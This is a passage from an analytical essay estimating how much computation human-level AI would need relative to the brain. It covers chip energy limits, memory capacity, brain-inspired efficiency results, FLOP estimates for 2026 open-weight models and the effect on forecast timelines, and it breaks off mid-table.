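Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher with a doctorate in physics, explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) why real chips still come close to Cannell's figure. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a bit along a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that is much easier. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about 500,000 times more energy than they need to. Byrnes lists several ways around this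 that seem sound in principle, but he doesn't expect manufacturers to adopt them soon.

DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil shared the prize. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organiser, who describes himself as a layman, writes that he had become much more sceptical and that Cannell's tile model is "likely invalid". He still finds many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. That seems fair. Engineers may well struggle to beat the brain's energy efficiency with the parts they know how to make, but not because of Landauer's limit.

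### Were the operations necessary?

Even if Cannell's energy figures were correct, they would show only how efficiently the brain uses energy to do what it does. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* parodied the argument as asking how much brain it takes to simulate one brain, and concluding that the brain is perfectly efficient at being itself. Cannell rejected this description because he compares the brain with physical limits, not with simulations of it. But how much of the brain's activity is necessary for thinking remains an open question.

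A commenter on the award announcement also objected that "synaptic operations" and FLOP/s aren't comparable. Judging the V100 by its transistors has the same problem, since the number of operations the parts perform needn't match the amount of arithmetic the whole system does.

Energy use is also a poor guide to how much computation a particular task requires. Sharna Jamadar and colleagues reviewed measurements of the brain's metabolism and concluded that effortful tasks use only 5 per cent more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). The resting brain may be doing plenty of useful work, but no one can tell from its power consumption.

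Cannell's claim about circuits is therefore more important for R. His best evidence comes from vision. People can recognise a complex scene in 100 milliseconds to a second, and each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about 10 milliseconds. That leaves time for only 10 to 100 steps, so Cannell concludes that the cortex learns circuits with close to the minimum number of steps. He also points out that trained image networks develop edge detectors similar to those in V1. Since he thinks the cortex uses one general learning system, he takes efficiency in vision as evidence of efficiency throughout the cortex.

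But a circuit with few steps can still use many operations or a lot of memory. One commenter gave the example of calculating the sine of a number in two ticks of a computer's clock, which would require an enormous table of stored answers. With 200 ticks, a short program could calculate it with almost no memory. A brain can't use the second kind of solution because its cells are too slow: 1,000 consecutive steps would take ten seconds. Cannell answered that parallel methods usually use less energy once the energy needed to fetch data from distant memory is included. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they use fewer operations.

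The similarity between brains and artificial networks is also weaker evidence because engineers got the idea for the networks from the brain, so both could be inefficient in the same way. Cannell replied that researchers tried many other approaches and this one worked best, and that evolution has come close to the optimum on many other measures.

He limits the claim to tasks that mattered during evolution and accepts that the brain is probably very inefficient at newer ones, such as multiplying large numbers. This exception is large because programming and most of science are also new.

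### A human mind on a 1982 processor

At the opposite extreme, Yudkowsky suggested in a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with poorer fine motor control. He guessed that human engineers might manage it on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or perhaps a thousand years. A fast 286 does about a million multiplications per second, so R would be about a billion relative to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

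A 286 processor's low speed is less of an obstacle than it looks. One programmer calculated that a 286 would need 1.1 seconds to apply even a very simple filter to a 320 by 240 pixel image, and concluded that it could never catch a ball. Another replied that a sensible program would check one pixel in sixteen to find the important object, then process only the area around it. That would cut the first search to about 0.07 seconds.

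Memory is harder to reduce. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes, which seems far too little to store what an adult knows, and the chip is too slow to recompute that knowledge whenever it is needed. Yudkowsky was also talking about software that a superintelligence might write, so even if he is right, his claim doesn't help the people building the first human-level system.

### How much does the brain store?

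Cannell's and Byrnes's estimates of the brain's memory capacity differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Cannell allows about 5 bits for each of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which gives 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. A lifetime of sensory input, compressed as far as possible, also comes to about 10¹⁵ bits, and he doubts this is a coincidence. But people forget nearly everything they see, so it isn't clear why the two numbers should match.

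In 2023, Byrnes estimated how much information a person's cortex stores. He supposed that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of information a language model does, such as vocabulary and facts. OpenAI's GPT-3 could probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and he guessed that it holds a hundred times as much of this information as any human. That gives 1 gigabyte for a person's share of this information and 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. Spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, 10 gigabytes is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

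He later raised his limit to 100 gigabytes because of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The text alone would take about 3 gigabytes, and Peek's memories of the books might take much more if he also remembered details of the pages.

The difference matters a great deal for hardware. Byrnes's example is the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It performs nearly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and can read 10¹² bytes per second from its memory.

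| Size of the memory | Times per second that 10¹² bytes per second can read all of it | Cards needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes (Byrnes, 2023) | 100 | 1 |
| 100 gigabytes (Byrnes, 2024) | 10 | 5 |
| 100 terabytes (one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses) | 0.01 | about 4,200 |

Five cards, each reading its own share in parallel, could get through 100 gigabytes about 50 times a second, which is probably fast enough. People also don't seem to search everything they know with each thought. Someone may need a hint before a painting reminds them of an old drawing, which suggests most memories are dormant at any moment.

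Cannell's own estimate is about 1,000 GPUs, which is consistent with using data-centre cards that have more memory than a gaming card. He estimates that they could run 1,000 copies of the same mind at roughly human speed. A GPU can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, so it works efficiently only if it uses each number many times, for instance in many copies of one mind. By the same reasoning, the chips Nvidia produced in 2021 matched about 5 million brains in operations per second, but had enough memory for only about 5,000 different brains.

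Storage also affects the energy estimate. Cannell uses his figure for wires to calculate that moving 10¹⁵ bits the three centimetres from memory to processor takes 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, which he sees as a major reason the brain stores its weights in the synapses that use them. By the same calculation, moving only 10 gigabytes at the same rate would take 24 watts.

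Cannell also objects to the low figures because compressed information takes more computation to use. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene compactly, for example, but a program has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. A large table of colours takes much more memory, but the program can look up the answer almost immediately. The brain might use a hundred trillion synapses to save operations in the same way.

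Byrnes doubts this because GPT-3, which is much more compact, doesn't seem to need more computation than the brain. If the cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. GPT-3 needs about a tenth of that to process a token, which is a word or part of one. But the comparison treats one token as equivalent to one thought, and it is unclear whether that favors GPT-3. Cannell thinks it implausible that people store so much less than a language model does, because people are more capable.

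### Why a learner may need spare memory

Byrnes now thinks he didn't distinguish carefully enough between the useful information in a brain and the brain's capacity to store information. A huge network trained on a single word has a large capacity but contains almost no useful information. Spare capacity can still help with learning, because a learner doesn't know in advance which ideas will turn out to be right.

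Suppose one of 1,000 possible rules is correct, and each observation rules out half the remaining candidates. A learner that can track all 1,000 will find the right rule after about ten observations. A learner with room for only ten rules has to test the 1,000 in a hundred batches, and it needs either new observations for each batch or a record of the old ones. After the search, both need to store only one rule. This could explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

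A finished system might therefore fit on a few cards even if training it took far more memory. A system that keeps learning as people do would need to keep some spare room, but Byrnes expects the brain uses this room in less than 1 per cent of its activity. He still sees a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level system, once developers have had a few years to improve the software.

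If Cannell is right about memory, removing redundant operations would hardly reduce the hardware needed for a single mind, because it would still take about 1,000 GPUs to hold it. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, those GPUs can together perform 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which already equals Bostrom's high estimate for a direct copy of the brain. Dividing that estimate by 1,000 would only let the same GPUs run more copies. If Byrnes is right, a few GPUs can hold everything a person knows, and how many more are needed depends on the number of operations.

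## Have brain-inspired designs saved computation in AI systems?

For decades, engineers have run small experiments on how many operations a mind needs, a question theory alone can't settle. They build a feature of the brain into an artificial network and measure how much computation it saves. A saving supports the idea only if it disappears when they remove the feature. The size of the saving also depends on the baseline, since almost any design looks efficient compared with a wasteful one.

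If copying the brain reduces the computation an AI system needs, the brain was already doing something efficient, which is a reason to expect a small R. If R is large, designs should instead need less computation as engineers remove their biological features.

### Cutting connections

A child's cortex has many more synapses than an adult's, because the brain removes a large share of them as it matures. In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla did something similar to artificial networks in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They estimated that deleting a connection would raise a network's error by ½hw², where w is the connection's weight and h measures how sharply the error curves as that weight varies. They then deleted the connections with the lowest values and retrained the network. Doing this to a network that read handwritten digits cut its number of parameters by a factor of four. Apart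 from its name, the method takes almost nothing from neuroscience, and it doesn't depend on knowing which synapses a brain removes or why.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained image classifiers, deleted the smallest weights, and reset the surviving weights to their original random values. Some networks with only 10 to 20 per cent of their connections left then learned as well as the full network had. They did worse when given fresh random values. The five- to tenfold saving applies to running the finished network. Finding one of these "winning tickets" required training the large network first, so producing the smaller network took more computation than training the large one alone.

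That factor doesn't apply to the brain, because it measures how much can be removed from networks that engineers deliberately made too large. An adult brain has already done much of its own pruning.

### Using part of a network at a time

Most neurons are silent at any given moment, and many of the largest language models now work in a loosely similar way. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through the same blocks of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits these blocks into many smaller networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a model that uses four of its 128 experts for each token.

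The table gives the resulting ratios for five models. The figures for the two V4 models come from their developer, DeepSeek, and those for Mistral Large 4 come from Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figures for the older Mixtral, and *SLEM* (2026) gives those for the small model from Liquid AI.

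| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 8.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 18% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |

The smallest dense model that performs equally well is a fairer baseline than the one behind the 33-fold ratio in the last row, which is a dense model of 1.6 trillion parameters that might be much more capable. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Mixtral matched Llama 2 70B, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, which implies a 5.4-fold saving. Even this probably overstates the saving from sparsity. A dense model of Mixtral's full size would use only 3.6 times as much computation as Mixtral, so unless a sparse model can beat a dense one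 of the same total size, the rest of the gain must come from something else, such as better training.

Removing selective routing from a mixture-of-experts model does remove the saving, because a model that sends every token to every expert does all the arithmetic that routing would have skipped. It is less clear that the idea came from the brain. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991 to stop different tasks from interfering with each other during learning. Noam Shazeer and colleagues, who scaled the method up for language models in 2017, wanted more capacity without more computation per token. Some of these researchers knew a lot about the brain, which may have influenced them indirectly, but the engineering reasons would have been enough.

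Engineers have also achieved savings of this size without drawing on biology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses the record of earlier text that it uses to process each new token. According to NVIDIA, it needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, when the text is a million tokens long.

Sparse models have drawbacks that a count of operations leaves out. All of the parameters still have to sit in memory, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that the router causes irregular memory access, which GPUs handle badly. Sparse models may also need more fresh data. The full title of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) states that mixtures of experts "overfit more to repeated data", meaning they memorise it instead of learning a general rule. That could matter for a machine that has to learn from as few examples as a person does.

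### From a worm to a phone

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and in 2020 Mathias Lechner and colleagues used its wiring as a template for a network that keeps a car in its lane. Signals pass from sensory neurons through two intermediate groups to motor neurons, with few connections between groups. The controller had 19 neurons and 253 synapses.

The widely reported figure of 19 neurons excludes the system's vision network. This conventional image-processing network turned the camera picture into 32 features for the worm-inspired part, and it held nearly all of the system's roughly 75,000 parameters. The team compared the system with driving networks that had millions of parameters, about a hundred times as many. Much of that saving must come from using a smaller vision network, whose design was not based on the worm.

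The neurons were also more elaborate than usual. Each one followed a differential equation that made its response speed depend on its input, and a computer had to solve this equation in many small steps. In 2022, members of the same group replaced the solver with an approximate formula and reported that the new networks ran 10 to 100,000 times faster. The largest saving in this line of work therefore came from removing a biological detail, though the speedup was measured against the group's own earlier design.

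Lechner and several of his co-authors later founded Liquid AI, which makes language models small enough for phones and laptops. In LFM2-8B-A1B, released in 2025, most layers mix each token with its close neighbours through gates that depend on the input. The company traces these gates back to the worm-inspired neurons, but the model no longer uses the worm's wiring or the differential equations. Much of its saving in computation comes from an ordinary mixture of experts, which uses four of the 32 experts in a layer for each token.

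### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues borrowed more openly from neuroscience in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). They list three principles: the brain processes information in a hierarchy of areas, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and feedback loops refine the result. Their model, HRM, has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. The fast module updates several times for each update of the slow one, and the model repeats this process for up to 16 rounds to improve its answer.

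HRM has 27 million parameters. After training on about 1,000 examples, it scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few demonstrations. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, scored 34.5 per cent.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then tested which parts of HRM accounted for its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that the model was impressive for its size, scoring 32 per cent on hidden puzzles. But when the testers replaced the two modules with a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's without any tuning. HRM also does more computation than that transformer, which may account for part of the gap. The rounds of refinement mattered far more than the two modules. Going from one round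 to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found much the same on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Networks that refine their answer repeatedly beat networks that answer in one pass, and a network without a hierarchy slightly outperformed HRM.

The loop is therefore essential, unlike the hierarchy. Wang and colleagues count feedback loops among the features they borrowed from the brain, so biology still deserves some credit. But ARC Prize points out that the loop resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier machine-learning design.

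### Smaller without the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the biological rationale altogether. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, uses one network with two layers where HRM uses two networks with four layers each. It keeps a draft answer and some working notes, and improves each in turn. With 7 million parameters it raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 40.3 to 44.6 per cent. On Sudoku she also put several of HRM's features back, one at a time:

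| Version | Parameters | Sudoku accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |
| TRM | 5 million | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 10 million | 82.4% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions | 10 million | 79.5% |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 5 million | 56.5% |

The most striking result, in the last row, is that TRM scores 31 points lower when it is trained with a shortcut from HRM. The usual way to train a looping network is to trace its errors back through every repetition, but HRM traces them only through the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues defended this partly on the grounds that a brain is unlikely to store the full history, which a computer can do.

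A large R predicts this pattern, but having fewer parameters does not reduce the number of operations here. TRM reuses its two layers so often that each round takes 42 layer passes, compared with 24 for HRM. On the ARC puzzles, the layers are about the same size in both models, so TRM has a quarter of the parameters but does about 1.75 times as much arithmetic. The Sudoku results do include a saving in computation. A version of TRM with only seven layer passes per round scored 63.2 per cent, still better than HRM, with less than a third as many passes.

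TRM's official ARC score also depends on trying 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote among the answers. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a slightly different version, which scored 40 per cent with the vote and 29.25 per cent with a single attempt. One attempt at a full 30 by 30 grid takes about 4 × 10¹² FLOP. This assumes 16 rounds of 42 layer passes, each using 3.5 million parameters. A thousand attempts take 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about as much as a language model with 49 billion active parameters uses for 40,000 tokens.

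These models are also very specialised. Each puzzle has its own learned identifier, and when Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifiers with blank or random ones, accuracy fell to zero. The models therefore need more training for each new puzzle, and ARC Prize observes that all the important task-specific training happens at test time. ARC Prize's verified run of HRM cost $1.48 per puzzle, including training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.88 per puzzle by early 2026. That price excludes the great expense of training the model, but Claude can also do many other things.

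### Spikes and brain-like chips

The units of a spiking network send spikes instead of numbers, and a unit that receives no spikes can stay idle. Neuromorphic chips are designed for this kind of computation, though the term is also used more loosely for hardware that keeps memory and processing together, as neurons do. The main goal is to use less energy, which is possible even when the number of operations rises.

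In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, into a hybrid with 5 billion parameters. In its spiking form, each 8-bit number becomes a sequence of seven time slots, of which about 36 per cent contain a spike. An average of 2.5 additions therefore replaces one multiplication and one addition. This slightly increases the number of operations, but an adder is a much simpler circuit than a multiplier. In simulations of a purpose-built chip, the spiking form used 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic.

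That is a factor of 1.9. For the previous version, the team had calculated a theoretical energy saving of more than 40 times, but against 16-bit arithmetic. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of baseline and from simulating a circuit instead of adding up ideal energies. *SpikingBrain* (2025), which describes that earlier version, also reports matching many open models with less than 2 per cent of the usual training data, but the developers started from a model that someone else had already trained.

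SpikingBrain2.0 is also fast with long documents. Given 4 million tokens, it starts to answer ten times sooner than Qwen3-4B. The gain comes from layers that use a compressed summary of the text, or selected blocks of it, instead of every earlier token. Spikes played no part, since the test ran on ordinary GPUs without them. Pan and colleagues compare this approach to the brain's selective memory, though the individual techniques come from language-model engineering. The saving also depends on long inputs. At 128,000 tokens, the converted model produces each further token more slowly than the original.

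In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Zhu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip. They estimate that it would generate tokens almost three times as fast as similar-sized transformers running on a small Nvidia computer, using about half the energy. The comparison overstates the chip's advantage, because one of those transformers averages 51 per cent on six language tests, while the adapted model averages about 40 per cent.

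The model's units exchange 16-bit numbers rather than imitating spikes, and most of its weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 times a fixed scale, so additions replace multiplications. Loihi 2 also stores the weights beside the circuits that use them. The same model needed about 25 times as much energy per generated token on an H100, a data-centre GPU, so much of the saving comes from the chip. But the GPU used a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2 to read a 16,000-token text, presumably because it can fetch each weight once and use it for many tokens.

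The energy needed to fetch weights also explains why spikes often fail to save energy on digital chips. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) pairs each spiking network with an ordinary one that can represent equally precise signals. The ordinary network fetches a weight once, while the spiking network fetches it again for every spike. With five time steps, the spiking network uses less energy only if fewer than 5.7 per cent of the possible spikes occur. *STEP* (2025) reports that a spiking transformer saved a little energy on arithmetic but used more overall, counting memory access.

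In the brain, by contrast, a neuron that fires once a second is active in only 0.1 per cent of one-millisecond steps, and its synapses hold their own weights. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta builds a general argument on differences like these. She argues that living tissue is efficient because it exploits the particular properties of its materials, and that a process that does so can't move to another material without becoming drastically less efficient. She concludes that human-like AI probably needs something close to living tissue, or a breakthrough in novel hardware. If she is right, R for a digital machine could be well below 1. Her argument is plausible for a machine that works the way the brain does, but much weaker for one that reaches the same result by another method, as a pocket calculator does.

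### What the savings imply for R

Sparse activation gives one of the clearest savings among these cases, but forecasters can't divide Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by that saving, because his estimate already leaves out silent neurons. A rough calculation suggests that the brain and current models are about equally sparse. If one token corresponds to 0.3 seconds of thought, the time Byrnes allows, and neurons fire at random 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, then between 3 and 26 per cent of neurons fire at least once per token. The models in the table use between 3 and 28 per cent of their parameters per token. The match depends on the debatable choice of 0.3 seconds, but it gives no reason to expect another large reduction from sparsity.

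The energy that neuromorphic chips save doesn't change R either. The faster worm-inspired neurons and TRM are better evidence for a reduction, since both improved when their designers removed biological features. But an estimate of one operation per spike never included differential equations or a hierarchy of timescales, so removing them can't lower it. These two results are more relevant to estimates for detailed copies, which do include such equations. Neither project started from a faithful copy of a brain circuit, and TRM's threefold saving in operations is for Sudoku, which brains are not especially good at.

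## What do current AI systems show about the computation that human-level work takes?

A language model's running cost is much easier to estimate than a brain's, because engineers know exactly what its parts do. To process one token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so

FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

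A model with 40 billion active parameters that generates 50 tokens a second performs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is about 1/250 of Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain.

### Two open-weight models

Developers of the leading closed models don't publish parameter counts, so a real example has to be an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, ranks open-weight models on an index of general ability. At the start of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI led with 337 points, and Amazon's Ergo was the best American one with 323. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Closed models had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier.

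Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion in total, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Assuming that all of them are active gives an upper limit on the compute needed to run it. A more realistic guess is that 5 per cent are active, as in Ergo. The table uses a measured speed for Kimi, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and an assumed speed for Ergo.

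| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Times below 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 55 billion | 50 | 5.5 × 10¹² | 180 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 5% active | 140 billion | 77 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 46 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, ceiling | 2.8 trillion | 77 | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 |

Even the upper limit is below 10¹⁵, so these models probably use less computation than a brain. This isn't certain, because Carlsmith's range for the brain starts at 10¹³, and the realistic figure for Kimi is about twice that.

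The comparison also depends on how fast the model runs, which is partly the provider's choice. Fifty tokens a second is more than ten times as fast as people talk, though nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to one second of silent thought. It may be fairer to compare whole jobs. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person uses 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in eight hours of work. Ergo could process about 260 million tokens with that much computation. Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 150 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a suite of ten evaluations. If the brain performs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, Ergo could process only 2.6 million tokens, and a long job might well use all of them.

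### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula ignores the cost of looking back at earlier text. In a standard transformer, every layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones and then combines information from them, which takes about four FLOP for each number in the layer's representation of a token. Suppose the 40-billion-parameter model has 60 layers and uses 8,000 numbers per token. Each earlier token then adds

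4 × 60 × 8,000 ≈ 1.9 million FLOP.

After 100,000 tokens, looking back at earlier tokens takes 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per new token, more than twice the 8 × 10¹⁰ used for the parameters. After a million, it takes 1.9 × 10¹², and the model needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to keep writing 50 tokens a second. This closes most of the 250-fold gap. Engineers therefore try hard to avoid this computation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model that accepts a million tokens and uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one.

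Hard problems also take many attempts, and agents (models that work through a job step by step with software tools) read a great deal as well as write. The price of a job puts a limit on how much. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs an average of $2.11 per task on the Intelligence Index, at $2 per million tokens of new input and $10 per million of output. So the average task can't involve more than about 1.06 million new tokens. With 5 per cent of the parameters active, that is 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or what a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s brain uses in five minutes. The ceiling is about 100 minutes. (Neither figure includes looking back.)

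Some projects are far bigger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes an internal test in which the model built a simulation of a walking human body over 167 "missions" and 420 separate reviews. The simulated person went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. If each mission and review took 100,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the project used 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about as much computation as the same brain does in four and a half hours.

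Memory is the most difficult of the omitted requirements. A model serving one user has to read all its active parameters for every token. With 40 billion active parameters at one byte each, producing 50 tokens a second requires reading 2 × 10¹² bytes per second. The RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's example, can read only half that, although the arithmetic would use about 5 per cent of its computing capacity. Data centres avoid this problem by serving many users at once, so that they can use each parameter they read for several people. The inactive parameters must be stored too. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 117 such cards. That is 28 times Byrnes's later limit for what a person's cortex stores, and about a forty-fifth of Cannell's figure for the brain.

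### What models of this size can do

Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets realistic programming jobs and checks the results with strict tests. The closed models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.2 and 66.4 per cent. Moonshot AI chose which results to present, but outside testing ranked the three models in the same order. Willison (2026) noted at the launch, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, two points above GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5.

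Office work is harder for it, or at least was in July. Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters but had less training after the initial stage, was tested on producing spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents based on thousands of input files. It took nearly an hour per task and met 51 per cent of the grading criteria, compared with 56 per cent for the leader, Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). So the model is doing recognisable professional work, but about half of it would fall short of what a client asked for.

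Researchers also measure a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can finish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR to estimate that closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open models reach the same level about 4.4 months later. It also estimates that when the best closed model succeeds half the time at 12-hour tasks, the best open model does so at about 7 hours. These estimates are becoming less reliable at the top end, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

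The most impressive results, proofs of long-standing mathematical conjectures that closed models produced in 2026, can't be included in the calculation. Outsiders don't know the models' sizes, so they can't say how many operations the proofs took. The figure of 5.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s is for a different model and shouldn't be applied to these proofs.

The same applies to robots, where the closed models are much weaker. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and succeeded every time at playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none managed both to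 get any laundry into the washing machine and to finish the job.

This weakness may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in one year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. However, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

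### GPT-3 and the language areas of the cortex

People made this kind of comparison when the models were much less capable than they are now. In 2023, Byrnes estimated that GPT-3 uses about a tenth as much computation per token as the brain's language areas use per thought.

Cannell thought GPT-3 and the brain's language areas used about the same amount of computation. If the whole brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁴, the language areas use only 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per thought. Cannell counted nearly 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for GPT-3, while Byrnes counted 3 × 10¹¹. Both counts cover a forward pass and a backward pass through the network, but Cannell allowed about two FLOP per parameter for each pass, while Byrnes's figure works out at about one. By Cannell's count, GPT-3 uses almost three times as much computation as the language areas if the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and about a quarter as much if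 it runs at 10¹⁴.

A network uses the backward pass to learn, so a trained model doesn't need it. By the two-FLOP rule, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the forward pass alone, which happens to be close to Byrnes's figure for both passes. But people learn while they think, so leaving out the backward pass would somewhat understate the computation the brain does.

Cannell also raised an objection about hardware. GPUs are fast at multiplying large, full tables of numbers, but most possible connections in the cortex don't exist. He estimated that a GPU running such a circuit directly would either need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with most operations being multiplications by zero, or have to fetch 10¹⁴ bytes per second from memory, a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can manage. This is a good argument against running a brain-like circuit on a gaming card. It has less force against Byrnes,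 who doesn't think every neuron needs a counterpart in software. He suspects that a group of a hundred neurons might turn out to be one functional unit that a program can implement quite differently.

They also disagreed about whether GPT-3 and the brain's language areas do the same job. Cannell cited studies in which the internal activity of language models predicts activity in people's brains, and called it uncontroversial that the two compute mostly the same thing. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which the visual cortex really is a convolutional network, but scientists have invented only fully connected ones. The scientists would find similar features in similar layers and wrongly conclude that the visual cortex was fully connected. They would probably miss how much faster it learns than a fully connected network.

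Cannell's strongest argument is about learning speed. He estimates that GPT-3 trained on between a hundred and a thousand times as much language as a person's language areas do. He thinks the brain can learn from so much less because its network is so much larger. Byrnes finds this argument coherent but thinks it is mostly wrong. If Cannell is right, the small amount of computation needed to run a trained language model is weak evidence of how much a machine would need in order to learn new work as quickly as people do.

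## How far does a smaller hardware requirement move the forecast?

A reduction factor becomes a number of years once we know how fast computing power grows. If the amount that a fixed budget buys multiplies by g every year, then after t years it has multiplied by gᵗ. A machine that needs R times less computing power becomes affordable t years sooner, where gᵗ = R. Solving for t gives

t = ln R / ln g.

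This is the same rule as T × log₂ R, but it uses a yearly growth factor because recent forecasts do. The table applies it to factors of 1,000 and 20. Duplicated and spare neurons seem able to justify a factor of about 20 at most. The 7-month doubling time for the world's total AI computing capacity is a figure from the research group Epoch AI, and it appears in the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The last row is a growth rate for effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

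| Growth of computing power | g | Years gained if R = 20 | Years gained if R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 18 months | 1.6 | 6.5 | 15 |
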